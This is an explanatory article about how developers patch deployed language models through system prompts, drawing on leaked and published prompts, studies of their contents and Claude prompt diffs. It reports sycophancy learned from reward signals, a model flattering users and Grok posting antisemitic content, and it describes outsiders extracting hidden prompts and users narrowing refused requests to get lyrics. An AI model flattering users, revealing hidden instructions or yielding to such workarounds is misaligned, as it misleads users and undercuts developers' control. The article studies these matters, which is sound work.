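# Correcting unwanted behaviour in deployed language models through the system prompt, and what the corrections reveal

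## What a system prompt is and what counts as a patch

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer of a language-model product places before the user's first message. The developer uses it to name the product, describe the tools the model may use, set a tone and lay down rules. Some rules are meant to correct something the model does more often than the developer wants, such as flattering the user or overusing a word. By late April 2026, for example, the instructions that OpenAI ships with Codex, its coding agent, included an order to "never talk about goblins" or any other creature, from trolls to pigeons, unless the user's request plainly called for it. The ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of "base instructions" for the model GPT-5.5, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never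 Talk About Goblins'*.

Training had accidentally given OpenAI's model a fondness for goblins, and the line was a quick way to keep them out of its answers to users. A patch is a line like this, which counters an unwanted tendency through the prompt without changing the model.

### From the keyboard to the answer

When someone types a question into a chat window, the application gives the model one long text made up of the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools (such as a search engine or a program that runs code), all the earlier messages and answers in the conversation, and the new question. Markers separate the parts and label where each came from. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the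 answer is complete. When the user sends another message, the application assembles the text again, including the system prompt, and the process repeats.

The system prompt usually comes at the top of this text, but it doesn't have to. From GPT-6.2 on, one of OpenAI's interfaces for programmers puts the contents of its "instructions" field after the conversation. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6.2* advises these programmers to put lasting instructions in a separate message at the front. This reduces cost because the system can reuse its earlier computation on a text as long as the beginning stays the same.

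A little notation makes the rest easier. Let *s* be the system prompt together with the tool descriptions, *x* the conversation up to and including the new message, *w* the weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds) and *y* the answer. The probability of a given answer is

$$p(y \mid s, x; w) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t}; w)$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's *t*-th token and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer that already exists at that point. A patch changes *s*. Training changes *w*. Developers have other means too, such as filters that check a finished answer, but those operate outside the formula.

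Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model opens 30 answers in 100 with a compliment, and that the rate falls to 2 in 100 when the developer adds a line against compliments. If the developer then deletes the line, the rate in new conversations returns to 30, because the patch never changed the weights *w*. Some compliments can still get through while the line is in place, because a patch shifts probabilities and does not delete words from the output as a filter would. Each answer also becomes part of *x* for the next turn, so a patch that changes the first answer changes the text from which the model predicts all the later ones.

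OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes a short command that removes every line containing the word "goblins" from the Codex instructions and launches the program with the rest. The command slightly shortens the prompt *s* and leaves the weights *w* unchanged, which makes the difference between the two unusually easy to try.

### How developers change the weights

A language model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. At that stage it can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers.

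One part of this training is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects example conversations with good answers, written by people or other models, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. The model learns to imitate the examples and can pick up whatever they have in common, including turns of phrase that nobody chose on purpose.

Reinforcement learning, the other main part, uses scores instead of examples. The model produces several answers to the same request, some procedure gives each a score, called the reward signal, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score might come from a program that checks whether code runs, a model trained to predict human ratings, or a model that grades answers against a written description of the style the developer wants. Training reinforces anything that raises the score, whether or not the developer intended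 it. If human raters give slightly higher marks to answers that agree with them, the model can learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users to please them rather than because it is warranted.

Developers can run both methods with a system prompt in the text, so that the model learns to answer in a way that suits that prompt. But the model has only one set of weights, so a change made under one prompt can alter its answers under another.

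### Why the model heeds the system prompt at all

The formula does not give *s* priority over *x*. Both are text that the model conditions on. If the developer has written "do not discuss creatures" and the user writes "tell me about creatures", the formula does not determine which instruction the model will follow. Whoever trains the model has to build that preference into its weights.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) treated this as a computer security problem. It compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, where a program can access anything on the machine. A sentence on a stranger's web page had, in effect, the same authority as an instruction from the developer. Operating systems solved this problem with privilege levels, and the paper proposed the same for models, so that when instructions conflict, the model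 follows the one with higher privilege. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to do this with three levels and synthetic examples of conflict, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The later paper extends the scheme to five levels, and its literature review found no published recipe that went beyond three or four.

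OpenAI sets out its current ordering in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline. Nobody can override Root rules, and guidelines are the weakest defaults. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example of each. A hard safety rule applies when a user asks for help with a bomb. A user who asks the model to roast them should generally get the roast, because the policy against abuse ranks below an explicit request.

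OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement for situations their instructions do not explicitly address. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and called the order of precedence "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions.

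OpenAI's removal of most of its detailed style guidance matters more for patches than the new values do. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the right style depends on the user's language, culture and preferences. A few firmer rules stayed, including that the model should treat questions objectively and should not slant an answer toward what it infers the person would like to hear, which is a form of sycophancy. A ban on a particular word the model overuses has no obvious place in such a document and fits more naturally in a product's system prompt.

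OpenAI describes the goblin line as a developer-prompt instruction, which would put it above the user and below the company's own System and Root rules. Other firms that build on OpenAI models also write at the Developer level, so they can patch a default tone but cannot switch off a hard rule. This order of precedence is stored in *w*, so a patch works only as well as training has taught the model to follow that order. OpenAI acknowledges, as Infobae also reports, that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

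### Three conditions for a patch

A system prompt may contain thousands of words, most of which may have nothing to do with bad habits. A line counts as a patch here if the model shows a tendency without it, the developer does not want that tendency, and the developer wrote the line to counter it. The goblin ban meets all three conditions, and OpenAI has confirmed each one: employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the references to the creatures at once, the company considered them a problem, and it added the line to reduce them. Most lines have no such confirmation, and four common types show where the limits of the definition lie.

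The standard case is a ban on opening an answer with praise. The ban is a patch if the model opens with praise without it. The wording makes that likely, since few people would forbid something that never happens, but the ban could also be a precaution or a leftover from an older model. Confirming that it is a patch requires either a statement from the developer or a run with the line removed from the prompt.

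Today's date is harder than it looks. Without it, a model may well assume that the current year is the year in which its training text ends, the developer certainly doesn't want that, and the line prevents it. One could call that a patch. The better reading is that the line supplies a fact. The weights stay fixed while the date changes daily, so no amount of training could replace the line, whereas training could in principle replace a ban on praise. An instruction such as "do not insist that recent events are impossible" is another matter, because it targets something the model does with the facts it has. (Developers do not always welcome even the bare fact. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, active in February 2026, bears the title "OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations", which is thin evidence, but of a plausible nuisance.)

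Most rules for using a tool are not patches either. A line saying that the search tool accepts one query at a time documents an interface, and without the tool there is no behaviour to correct. But a rule such as "Do not search for things you already know" is a patch if the model has been searching needlessly.

A persona description asks for something the model would not otherwise do, so it falls outside the definition of a patch. One example is OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" style, which began by calling the model "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Another is an instruction in the Codex prompt that the tone of the final answer must match the model's personality. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reproduces this instruction from the same passage as the goblin ban, which is a patch. The definition therefore has to apply to single lines, not whole prompts.

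Whether a tendency is unwanted depends on how the model is used. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 guide lists behaviours the company has seen in the new models and offers prompt text for each. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and the suggested prompt text begins by telling it to avoid ending its turn while the task is incomplete. That line is a patch for a company that runs long unattended coding jobs, but a company whose product moves customers' money may want the pause and leave the line out.

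Whether a line counts as a patch can also depend on the model. OpenAI advises programmers who move to GPT-6.2 Astra to revisit instructions like "be concise", because the model already writes more concisely by default. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns more generally against copying every instruction over from an old prompt, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track and the leftover instructions can make a newer model's answers mechanical. A line that corrected one model can therefore be unnecessary for the next. If it stays in the prompt, a reader can learn something from it about the old model, but perhaps nothing about the current one.

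### Speed and reach

The main advantage of a patch is speed. A developer can write a line, try it on a batch of test conversations and ship it within hours, then remove it just as quickly if it makes things worse. To change the weights, developers have to find the cause, alter the training data or the reward signal, train the model, and check that it hasn't become worse in other ways. OpenAI removed the reward responsible for the goblins and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company understood the cause, so it patched that model through the system prompt.

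A developer can withdraw a model's weights quickly if an older version is still available, but making a better version is slow. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, when automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

The drawback of this speed is limited coverage, because a patch affects only the requests that include it. The goblin line is in the instructions for Codex, so a programmer who calls GPT-5.5 through the API (the interface by which other software sends requests to a model) with their own prompt gets the model without that line. If they want a ban on goblins, they must write it themselves. The same limit applies to the prompt text in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 guide, which the company thinks will help but has to ask outside developers to paste in.

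In its release notes for 22 January 2026, OpenAI announced a "Personality System Prompt Update" that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and mentioned only ChatGPT. On 10 February it announced another change to the same model's tone, this time "in ChatGPT and the API". OpenAI did not explain there how it made the second change, but editing ChatGPT's prompt could not have affected API developers who write their own, so it more likely changed the model's weights.

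Coverage also affects what outsiders can learn. A user who complains about ChatGPT is describing the joint effect of the system prompt and the weights, and cannot tell from the chat which one caused the problem. A researcher who calls the same model through the API can hold the weights fixed and vary the prompt line by line, but the results describe the model under the researcher's prompt and may not apply to the product.

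## What published and leaked prompts contain, and how far they can be trusted

The most direct evidence about patches is the text of the prompts, which a few developers publish. Anthropic posts the prompts for its Claude chat apps in its release notes, in dated entries going back to July 2024. OpenAI's open-source release of Codex includes a file that Gizmodo took to be the entire system prompt for GPT-5.5 in that program. xAI keeps a public GitHub repository with prompts for its Grok chat assistant and the Grok bot on X. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison writes in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that Mistral ships the prompts of its coding agent, Vibe, as readable files in the program's source code.

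For most other products, the prompt text comes from outsiders who get the models to output it, and volunteers collect the results on GitHub. In *CL4R1T4S*, the pseudonymous collector Pliny (2025) asks contributors for a model's name, some context and the date of extraction "if known", so a file may be undated. Sometimes the text appears on a company's own website. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes one such case, in which anyone could read the prompts for Grok's therapist, romantic companion and conspiracy theorist personas.

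### What fills the prompts

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) merged four of these collections in June and July 2026 into a set of 407 files from 62 vendors. Anthropic had published 31 of the files, and outsiders had extracted or reconstructed the other 376. More than half of the files come from two vendors, OpenAI (113) and Anthropic (97), so the set is less broad than the number of vendors suggests.

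The same document often reaches several collections. To find copies, the researchers cut each text into overlapping sequences of five words and compared files from the same vendor. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in two files, their similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 0 when the files share no sequence and 1 when they share all of them. Two files with a score of 0.85 or more counted as copies unless their names showed that they belonged to different models. The exception matters because a vendor may give two models almost the same prompt. Prompts released on the same day for Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet can score 0.97. The check found 29 groups of copies covering 66 files, which leaves 370 distinct documents. The researchers kept the copies in most of their analyses, so a document that three volunteers collected counts three times in the totals.

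They then split the prompts into paragraph-like blocks and used a program to assign each block to one of eight categories based on its wording. Blocks about tools and protocols, such as the rules for calling a search engine or editing a file, contain 58.0% of the words. Formatting and style account for 12.4%, memory and context for 7.4%, and safety policy for 5.4%. The program puts a block with several purposes entirely in the category it matches best, so a safety warning in the middle of a tool description counts as tool text.

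The program misfiled many blocks in a pilot check. Of 48 blocks, six from each category, it had filed 35 (73%) correctly, including four of the six for tools and four of the six for safety. The check was automated, with no independent human coding, and six blocks are too few to estimate a category's error rate precisely. But even if the pilot's error rates held for the whole set and every misfiled word were really about safety, tools would still make up about 39% of the text and safety about 37%. It's therefore reasonable to believe that these prompts contain more about tools than about safety, but the figures of 58% for tools and 5% for safety are rough.

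The most forceful lines show a similar pattern. Patsakis and colleagues collected 4,725 lines with markers such as CRITICAL, NEVER or DO NOT, and sorted them by subject. Tool use accounts for 639 lines, followed by file editing (478) and formatting (468). Only 56 concern harmful content.

This ratio depends partly on which prompt writers use capitals. The Claude 4 prompt of May 2025 forbids help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in an ordinary sentence with no words in capitals, while the search instructions in a leaked copy repeat CRITICAL and NEVER in their copyright rules. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes both passages. The nine subjects that Patsakis and colleagues list cover at most 2,434 of the 4,725 forceful lines, so at least 48% of those lines are about something else or have no subject the program could identify.

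### Published and leaked copies of the same prompt

The collections hold both Anthropic's published prompt and a leaked copy for five Claude models. Patsakis and colleagues compared each pair by containment, the share of five-word sequences in the published text that also appear verbatim in the leaked one.

| Model | Published words | Leaked words | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
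| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Mean | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

The balance of subjects differs sharply between the two versions. Safety policy takes up 34.5% of the published text on average but 8.9% of the leaked text, while the share for tools rises from 17.1% to 57.2%. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic shows the public a more safety-minded prompt than the one it uses. But the leaked copies are also six or seven times as long. Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives approximate word counts for safety:

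$$0.345 \times 3{,}080 \approx 1{,}060 \qquad\qquad 0.089 \times 20{,}215 \approx 1{,}800$$

The leaked copies contain more safety text than the published ones, but it makes up a smaller share of the prompt because the text about tools increases by a much larger factor, from roughly 530 words to 11,600.

Anthropic's *System prompts* states that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use versions it does not publish. An earlier version of the page, which opened with the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, did not have this note. The figure for Sonnet 4.6 may be low because the leaked copy came from a chat that used a different version of the prompt, has a different date, or is inaccurate.

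### Instructions for and against the user

Even a long prompt about tools can contain an instruction that matters a great deal to the user. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the prompts of 88 commercial products, drawn from six public collections, for such instructions. It used eight headings, including truthfulness, privacy, user agency and the handling of unsafe requests. An instruction is protective if it supports one of these aims, such as an order never to make things up. It is problematic if it undermines one, such as an order to assume that a command succeeded when its output is missing. The audit deliberately excludes a product's core logic, meaning the instructions it needs to do its job.

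Claude Opus 4.6 proposed candidate passages, trained annotators screened them, and three experts settled the final labels. The experts labelled a passage problematic only if all three agreed, because a false accusation could damage a product's reputation. The paper gives 3,249 instructions as its headline figure but describes a final dataset of 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages, with 2,346 labels protective and 74 problematic. The experts set aside another 44 labels as borderline, including some on passages that tell a model to mimic a human or never to suggest ending a conversation.

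Of the 88 products, 87 have at least one protective instruction and 34 have at least one problematic one, often in the same prompt. Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15.0 to 38.4, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that developers pay more attention to users. But the average prompt grew faster, from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so the number of protective instructions per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to less than 1.3. The faster growth of the rest of the text fits with how much of it is about tools.

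The trend is also based on different products in different periods. It looks more reliable within single model families, where the count rose from 26 to 81 across six generations of Claude, from 25 to 83 for OpenAI's GPT models and from 5 to 21 for Grok. But longer captures yield higher counts, and some volunteers capture more than others.

Lin and colleagues could also only audit prompts that someone had managed to obtain, so products with easily extracted prompts and technically minded users are probably over-represented. A company that guards its prompt well might be hiding instructions its users would object to, or just protecting its engineering work. Nobody can tell from the sample which way this skews the results. The researchers left the four products from 2026 out of the trend because there were too few.

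### Where patches could be hiding

Neither group counted patches, and they couldn't have done so from the text alone, because a prompt doesn't show how the model would behave without a given line. Their categories do suggest which parts of a prompt to check for patches.

In the word counts, the formatting and style blocks are the obvious place to look for patches, which would include bans on bullet points, opening compliments and particular overused words. The 229 forceful lines about accuracy and invented facts probably contain more. Some patches must also be among the tool instructions, where a rule against needless searches would go, so the 12.4% for formatting and style is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of patches.

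The audit's labels cover a different set of instructions. The audit classes "Do what has been asked; nothing more, nothing less" as protecting user agency, and the instruction looks very much like a correction for a model that does extra work nobody requested. But the goblin ban doesn't affect anyone's rights or safety, so the audit probably wouldn't label it.

Patsakis and colleagues found that negative commands make up 31.7% of all commands in chat prompts and 29.0% in coding agents' prompts. These shares are an unreliable measure of how many commands correct unwanted behaviour, because a developer can phrase a correction positively, by asking for prose instead of forbidding lists, and can forbid something the model has never done.

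Willison offers a better rule of thumb, which is that a system prompt often reads as a list of what the model used to do before someone told it not to. He compares prompts to warning signs, which make one suspect that somebody once did something very stupid. The Claude 4 prompt supports him, since it discourages lists in several places, which would be odd if the model rarely made them. Other prohibitions have a different history. A long section against reproducing song lyrics appeared in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) doubts that this was a coincidence. The model may have been reciting lyrics too freely, but the lawsuit alone would be a sufficient reason to add the section.

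### Values or configuration

People who collect leaked prompts often read them as evidence of companies' undisclosed views. Pliny presents his collection as a way to see which "ethical/political frames" companies build in, and warns that someone who doesn't know a system's prompt is talking to a "shadow-puppet". 404 Media thought the exposed Grok personas offered some insight into how their creators see the world.

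Patsakis and colleagues argue that a leaked prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of values. Breunig and Copes reach much the same view from reading Claude's prompts. Breunig's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* compares a system prompt to the "settings" or "preferences" of a language model. Copes's *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts* finds that telling the assistant what kind of character to be is a small part of what the latest prompt does, and that rules are added and removed like code in an ordinary software project.

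The word counts support this reading of the typical prompt, but they are weak evidence about any particular prompt. One sentence can decide a policy, as Patsakis and colleagues acknowledge, yet it barely affects a word count. In July 2025, for example, xAI blamed antisemitic posts by Grok on prompt text that included a line telling the model it was not afraid to offend people who are "politically correct".

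The two sides are also partly talking about different products. One of the researchers sorted the files by hand and classified 152 of the 155 chat prompts as expressing caution or a commitment to truth-seeking, but every prompt for a coding agent, autonomous agent, app builder or search tool as operational. Someone who has mostly read chatbot prompts therefore has good reason to see values in them.

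Comparing companies this way is riskier. Anthropic's files mention kinds of harm 6,192 times and OpenAI's 1,042 times, a ratio of about six to one. But Anthropic's prompts are much longer, and per 10,000 words the figures are 69.0 and 37.0, a ratio of less than two to one. Even the corrected figures are weak evidence of how the models behave. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and leave the subject out of the prompt, so a prompt without safety rules doesn't show that its developer is indifferent to safety.

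It is more useful to start by reading a system prompt's corrective lines as configuration than as statements of the company's values. A line against flattery overrides a default, and it suggests how the model behaves without that line. Reading it as a statement of values adds only that somebody at the company disliked that behaviour.

### Checking whether a text is real and complete

With open-source software such as Codex, anyone can read the instructions in the program itself. A leaked prompt needs other support, and the usual test is whether separate copies agree. For 50 of their 88 products, Lin and colleagues found a text for the same product in another collection. They measured the overlap as

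$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

where *m* is the number of matching characters and *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two texts. In 22 cases the best match exceeded 70%, and eight were practically identical.

A low score doesn't show that a text is fake, because one copy may include more of the prompt than the other. One copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters and another, which includes the full tool definitions, has 237,000. Even if the longer text contained every character of the shorter one, the formula would give only 60%. A high score can also mislead, because if one volunteer copied the file from another, the two matching copies are a single piece of evidence. Most texts have no second copy to compare. Patsakis and colleagues found no duplicate in another collection for 341 of their 407 files.

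Extracting a prompt several times gives some protection against invented text. Maintainers of the collections told Lin and colleagues that they do this in separate chats and check that the results agree, since a model that makes up a prompt is unlikely to make up the same one every time. Willison used this test on ChatGPT's study mode, got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably real. But a model can also return the same wrong prompt every time. When a user got a prompt out of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, Willison pointed out that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a web search.

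Overlap with an officially published text is stronger evidence, and in four of the five Claude pairs the leaked copy contains 76% to 94% of the published sequences. This confirms only the part that Anthropic published. The other 17,000 or so words in an average leaked copy have no official counterpart, and a forger could easily have pasted the public text above an invented section. Patsakis and colleagues found no comparable archive from any other vendor in the four collections.

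They also found that leaked copies are a poor record of how prompts change. In a series of leaked Claude prompts, each new version added and removed about 15,000 words in total, compared with 1,300 to 1,400 in Anthropic's own published series. Some of the difference may come from real changes in tool instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish, but some surely comes from volunteers capturing more of the prompt some times than others.

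The model's behaviour can also help show whether a prompt is authentic. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison sent the same request and got an almost identical reply, including the axolotl, which would be hard to explain if that text were not in use. Behaviour can also show that a hidden text exists without showing its wording. In August 2025 GPT-5 gave him the correct date through the API although he hadn't supplied it, so some hidden text must have included it. Another user extracted what may be that text, which Willison suspected was accurate but could not confirm.

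Published prompts raise fewer doubts about authenticity, but they are incomplete. Anthropic leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools and publishes no prompts for Claude Code or Cowork, its products for programming and office work. The history of xAI's public repository did not include the line about political correctness that the company blamed for Grok's posts. Willison noted at the time that xAI updated the repository by hand.

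Gaps like these can make a rule look deleted when it has only moved. The published prompt for Fable 5 let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The one for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention this ability. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, its reply described detailed rules for ending a chat and attributed them to one of several blocks added after the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. Models' accounts of themselves are often wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that it uses prompt versions it does not publish.

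## What changes between prompt versions show

Comparing two prompts from different days shows which lines the developer added, changed or deleted in between, whereas a single prompt doesn't date its lines. A longer series also shows which deleted lines came back. Such comparisons focus mainly on Claude because Anthropic keeps its old prompts online. A rule that disappears from a published prompt may only have moved, as the one on ending conversations did, but its disappearance is still worth recording.

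### Lining up the prompts

*Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) describes how Willison prepared Anthropic's published prompts for diff, a program that marks the differences between two texts. He had Claude Code split the company's page into one file per model and per model family, and store them in git, which most software projects use to keep their history. Each version was backdated to the day Anthropic published it. In September 2026 he replaced this with a collection that updates itself daily and includes a short summary of each change. An OpenAI model writes the summaries, because Willison doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own system prompt when that prompt might affect its opinions.

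Diff compares wording, so a person has to decide what a change means. Between July and October 2026, the prompt for Claude Opus 5 changed the spelling "judgement" to "judgment", and diff marks that the same way it would mark a new safety rule. When a rule moves, diff shows a deletion and an addition, and it's easy to notice only the deletion. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, a comparison of two 2025 versions of Anthropic's coding agent, includes "NEVER commit changes unless explicitly asked" in a list of deleted workarounds that training had probably made unnecessary. But the post also quotes the new version's section on git, which contains almost the same rule.

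The choice of earlier prompt also affects what counts as an addition. Willison compared the Fable 5.1 prompt with the Fable 5 prompt and counted a request for "focused, brief, and concise" answers as an addition. It was new to the Fable models, but the Opus 4.8 prompt had contained the same sentence in May, before either Fable model came out.

### From Claude 3.7 to Claude 4

In May 2025 Breunig read an extracted copy of the prompt for Claude 3.7 and thought some lines looked like hotfixes, which are quick repairs to software already in use. One line required Claude to number each letter when counting the letters in a word. Models often got such questions wrong, partly because they process tokens rather than letters. Another required Claude to quote each premise of a classic puzzle before solving it, because people like to trick models with slightly altered versions. His favourite was an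 instruction to avoid hackneyed imagery and predictable rhymes in poems.

Claude 4 came out later that month. Breunig (2025) compared the two prompts and reported that all the hotfixes were gone. He then asked the new model how many R's there are in "strawberry", and it answered correctly. The new prompt also banned opening an answer by calling the question good, fascinating, profound or anything else positive, which Claude 3.7's prompt had not done.

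From this he proposed a cycle in which Anthropic notices an unwanted behaviour, patches the prompt, trains the fix into the next model, and deletes the line. The cycle restarts when new problems emerge after that model's training and need new patches. The idea is plausible, but he observed only some of the steps.

| Step, for letter-counting | What Breunig had | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 miscounts without the line | The wording of the line | Inferred |
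| Anthropic puts the line in the prompt | An extracted copy of the prompt | Observed |
| Anthropic trains Claude 4 to count | Nothing direct | Inferred |
| The line is missing from Claude 4's prompt | The two prompts side by side | Observed |
| Claude 4 counts correctly without it | One reported question | Observed once |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. By 2025 the strawberry question was so famous that the right answer had probably appeared many times in Claude 4's training text, so the model could have answered correctly without being better at counting. A better check would be to ask both models to count letters in a hundred unfamiliar words, testing Claude 3.7 with and without the counting line in its prompt. Breunig reports no comparison of poems either. Anthropic may have just decided that hackneyed poetry didn't deserve a line in the prompt.

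He is more confident about the ban on praise than the evidence supports. He calls it "clearly inspired" by the GPT-4o episode about a month earlier, when an OpenAI model became notorious for flattery, and thinks the episode came too late for Anthropic to train against the habit. The dates are consistent with this, but if OpenAI's problem prompted the ban, the ban is weaker evidence that Claude itself flattered people.

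*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* makes the same inference about a different product. The new version removed 26 lines from the system prompt and added 7, and the post suggests that reinforcement learning had trained Sonnet 4.5 to follow several of the deleted rules. It reports no test of the old model without those rules or the new model with them, so it adds little support for Breunig's hypothesis.

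### A patch that Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic sometimes patches a problem through the system prompt first and plans to retrain the model later. Better evidence for this comes from the system card (the testing report published with a new model) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic acknowledges there that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and had room for improvement in parts of child safety. It writes that these problems were "largely dealt with by updates to the claude.ai system prompt" and that it is working to address them in training.

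The system card passage does not identify the lines, but the published prompts suggest which ones they were. Anthropic's documentation publishes the same English prompts under page titles in several languages. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) contains the prompt of 28 May, and *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) contains the one that followed twelve days later. Apart from a paragraph on illegal drugs, the safety text added in the second prompt mostly concerns the two areas that the system card mentions. For example, one line instructs Claude not to name a diagnosis that the person hasn't brought up, and another instructs it to describe grooming in general terms instead of compiling lists of typical phrases.

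Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, followed on 24 July. Its launch prompt has neither of these lines. If Anthropic had written them as general policy, they would probably appear there too. They look more like corrections for one model, although separate teams might maintain the two prompts and only occasionally copy from each other.

The final step of Breunig's cycle had not happened by September. The prompt for Fable 5.1 keeps both lines and adds another, which instructs Claude not to agree that self-harm helps someone, even if the person claims that it does. The new training may not have worked well enough, or Anthropic may keep such lines as a precaution regardless of the training, which would be reasonable on a subject this serious.

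### The trail of "honestly"

Verbal habits make better test cases, because a ban on the word "honestly" serves no safety or legal purpose. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) identifies a line against "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" as another hotfix. He thinks the overuse of "honestly" was hard to train out of Fable 5.1, or that someone reported it too late.

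In a later edition of the post, Breunig tracks nine instructions across four models, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. He concludes that training makes many such instructions unnecessary and that the improvement sometimes lasts, but that "honestly", "straightforward" and "actually" were regressions, meaning habits that had gone away and then come back.

Anthropic's published prompts mostly fit this account. Besides the two above, they include *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026). The table lists them by date and records two other passages that changed.

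| Prompt | Words to avoid | Rule on lists | Paragraph against reliance on Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | genuinely, honestly, actually | strict | yes |
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | none | strict | yes |
| Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | relaxed | no |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | relaxed | no |
| Opus 4.7, 30 October 2026 | none | strict | no |
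| Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | relaxed | no |

The ban on these words is in the prompt for Opus 4.8, absent for Fable 5, and back for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The May version only lists the words, while the July version adds that Claude is honest by default and that such modifiers "come off as disingenuous".

The most useful comparison is between the revised prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, which Anthropic published on the same day, 30 October 2026. Only the Opus 5 prompt has the line. If Anthropic simply disliked the words, it could easily have added the line to both prompts, so Opus 4.7 probably uses the words less than Opus 5 does. But Anthropic may also care less about style in an old model that it keeps for people who prefer it.

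The gap in the Fable 5 prompt is harder to interpret. Fable 5 may not have overused these words, or Anthropic may not have noticed the habit in time to correct it. A missing line is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the habit.

After launch, Opus 5's prompt also gained a paragraph on plain writing, which lists "honest caveat" among the stock phrases Claude should avoid. The model may have started using this phrase as a substitute when it stopped using "honestly", or it may just as well have used both from the start.

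Neither Breunig's post nor Anthropic's prompt pages give figures for how often any of these models uses the words. Anyone with API access could measure this, because Anthropic states that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API. A few hundred ordinary questions would be enough, each put to Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 once with the line in the prompt and once without it.

### Other reasons to add a line

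The step from "the developer added a line" to "the model had this tendency" is an inference about causes, and a short formula shows what it depends on. Let *T* mean that the model has the tendency and *L* that the developer adds a line against it. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid L)}{P(\lnot T \mid L)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\lnot T)} \times \frac{P(L \mid T)}{P(L \mid \lnot T)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the line indicates that the model has the tendency. For a ban on goblins it is very large, because a developer would have almost no reason to write one unless a model kept mentioning them. Any other reason to write the line raises $P(L \mid \lnot T)$ and weakens the evidence.

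The two music publishers' lawsuit may explain the section against song lyrics in Fable 5.1's prompt, but the level of detail suggests that the lawsuit wasn't the only reason for it. The section covers users who paste in a song one line at a time and describe it as their own, and users who repeat a refused request in narrower terms. Someone at Anthropic had probably seen requests like these succeed, or had at least tried hard to imagine them.

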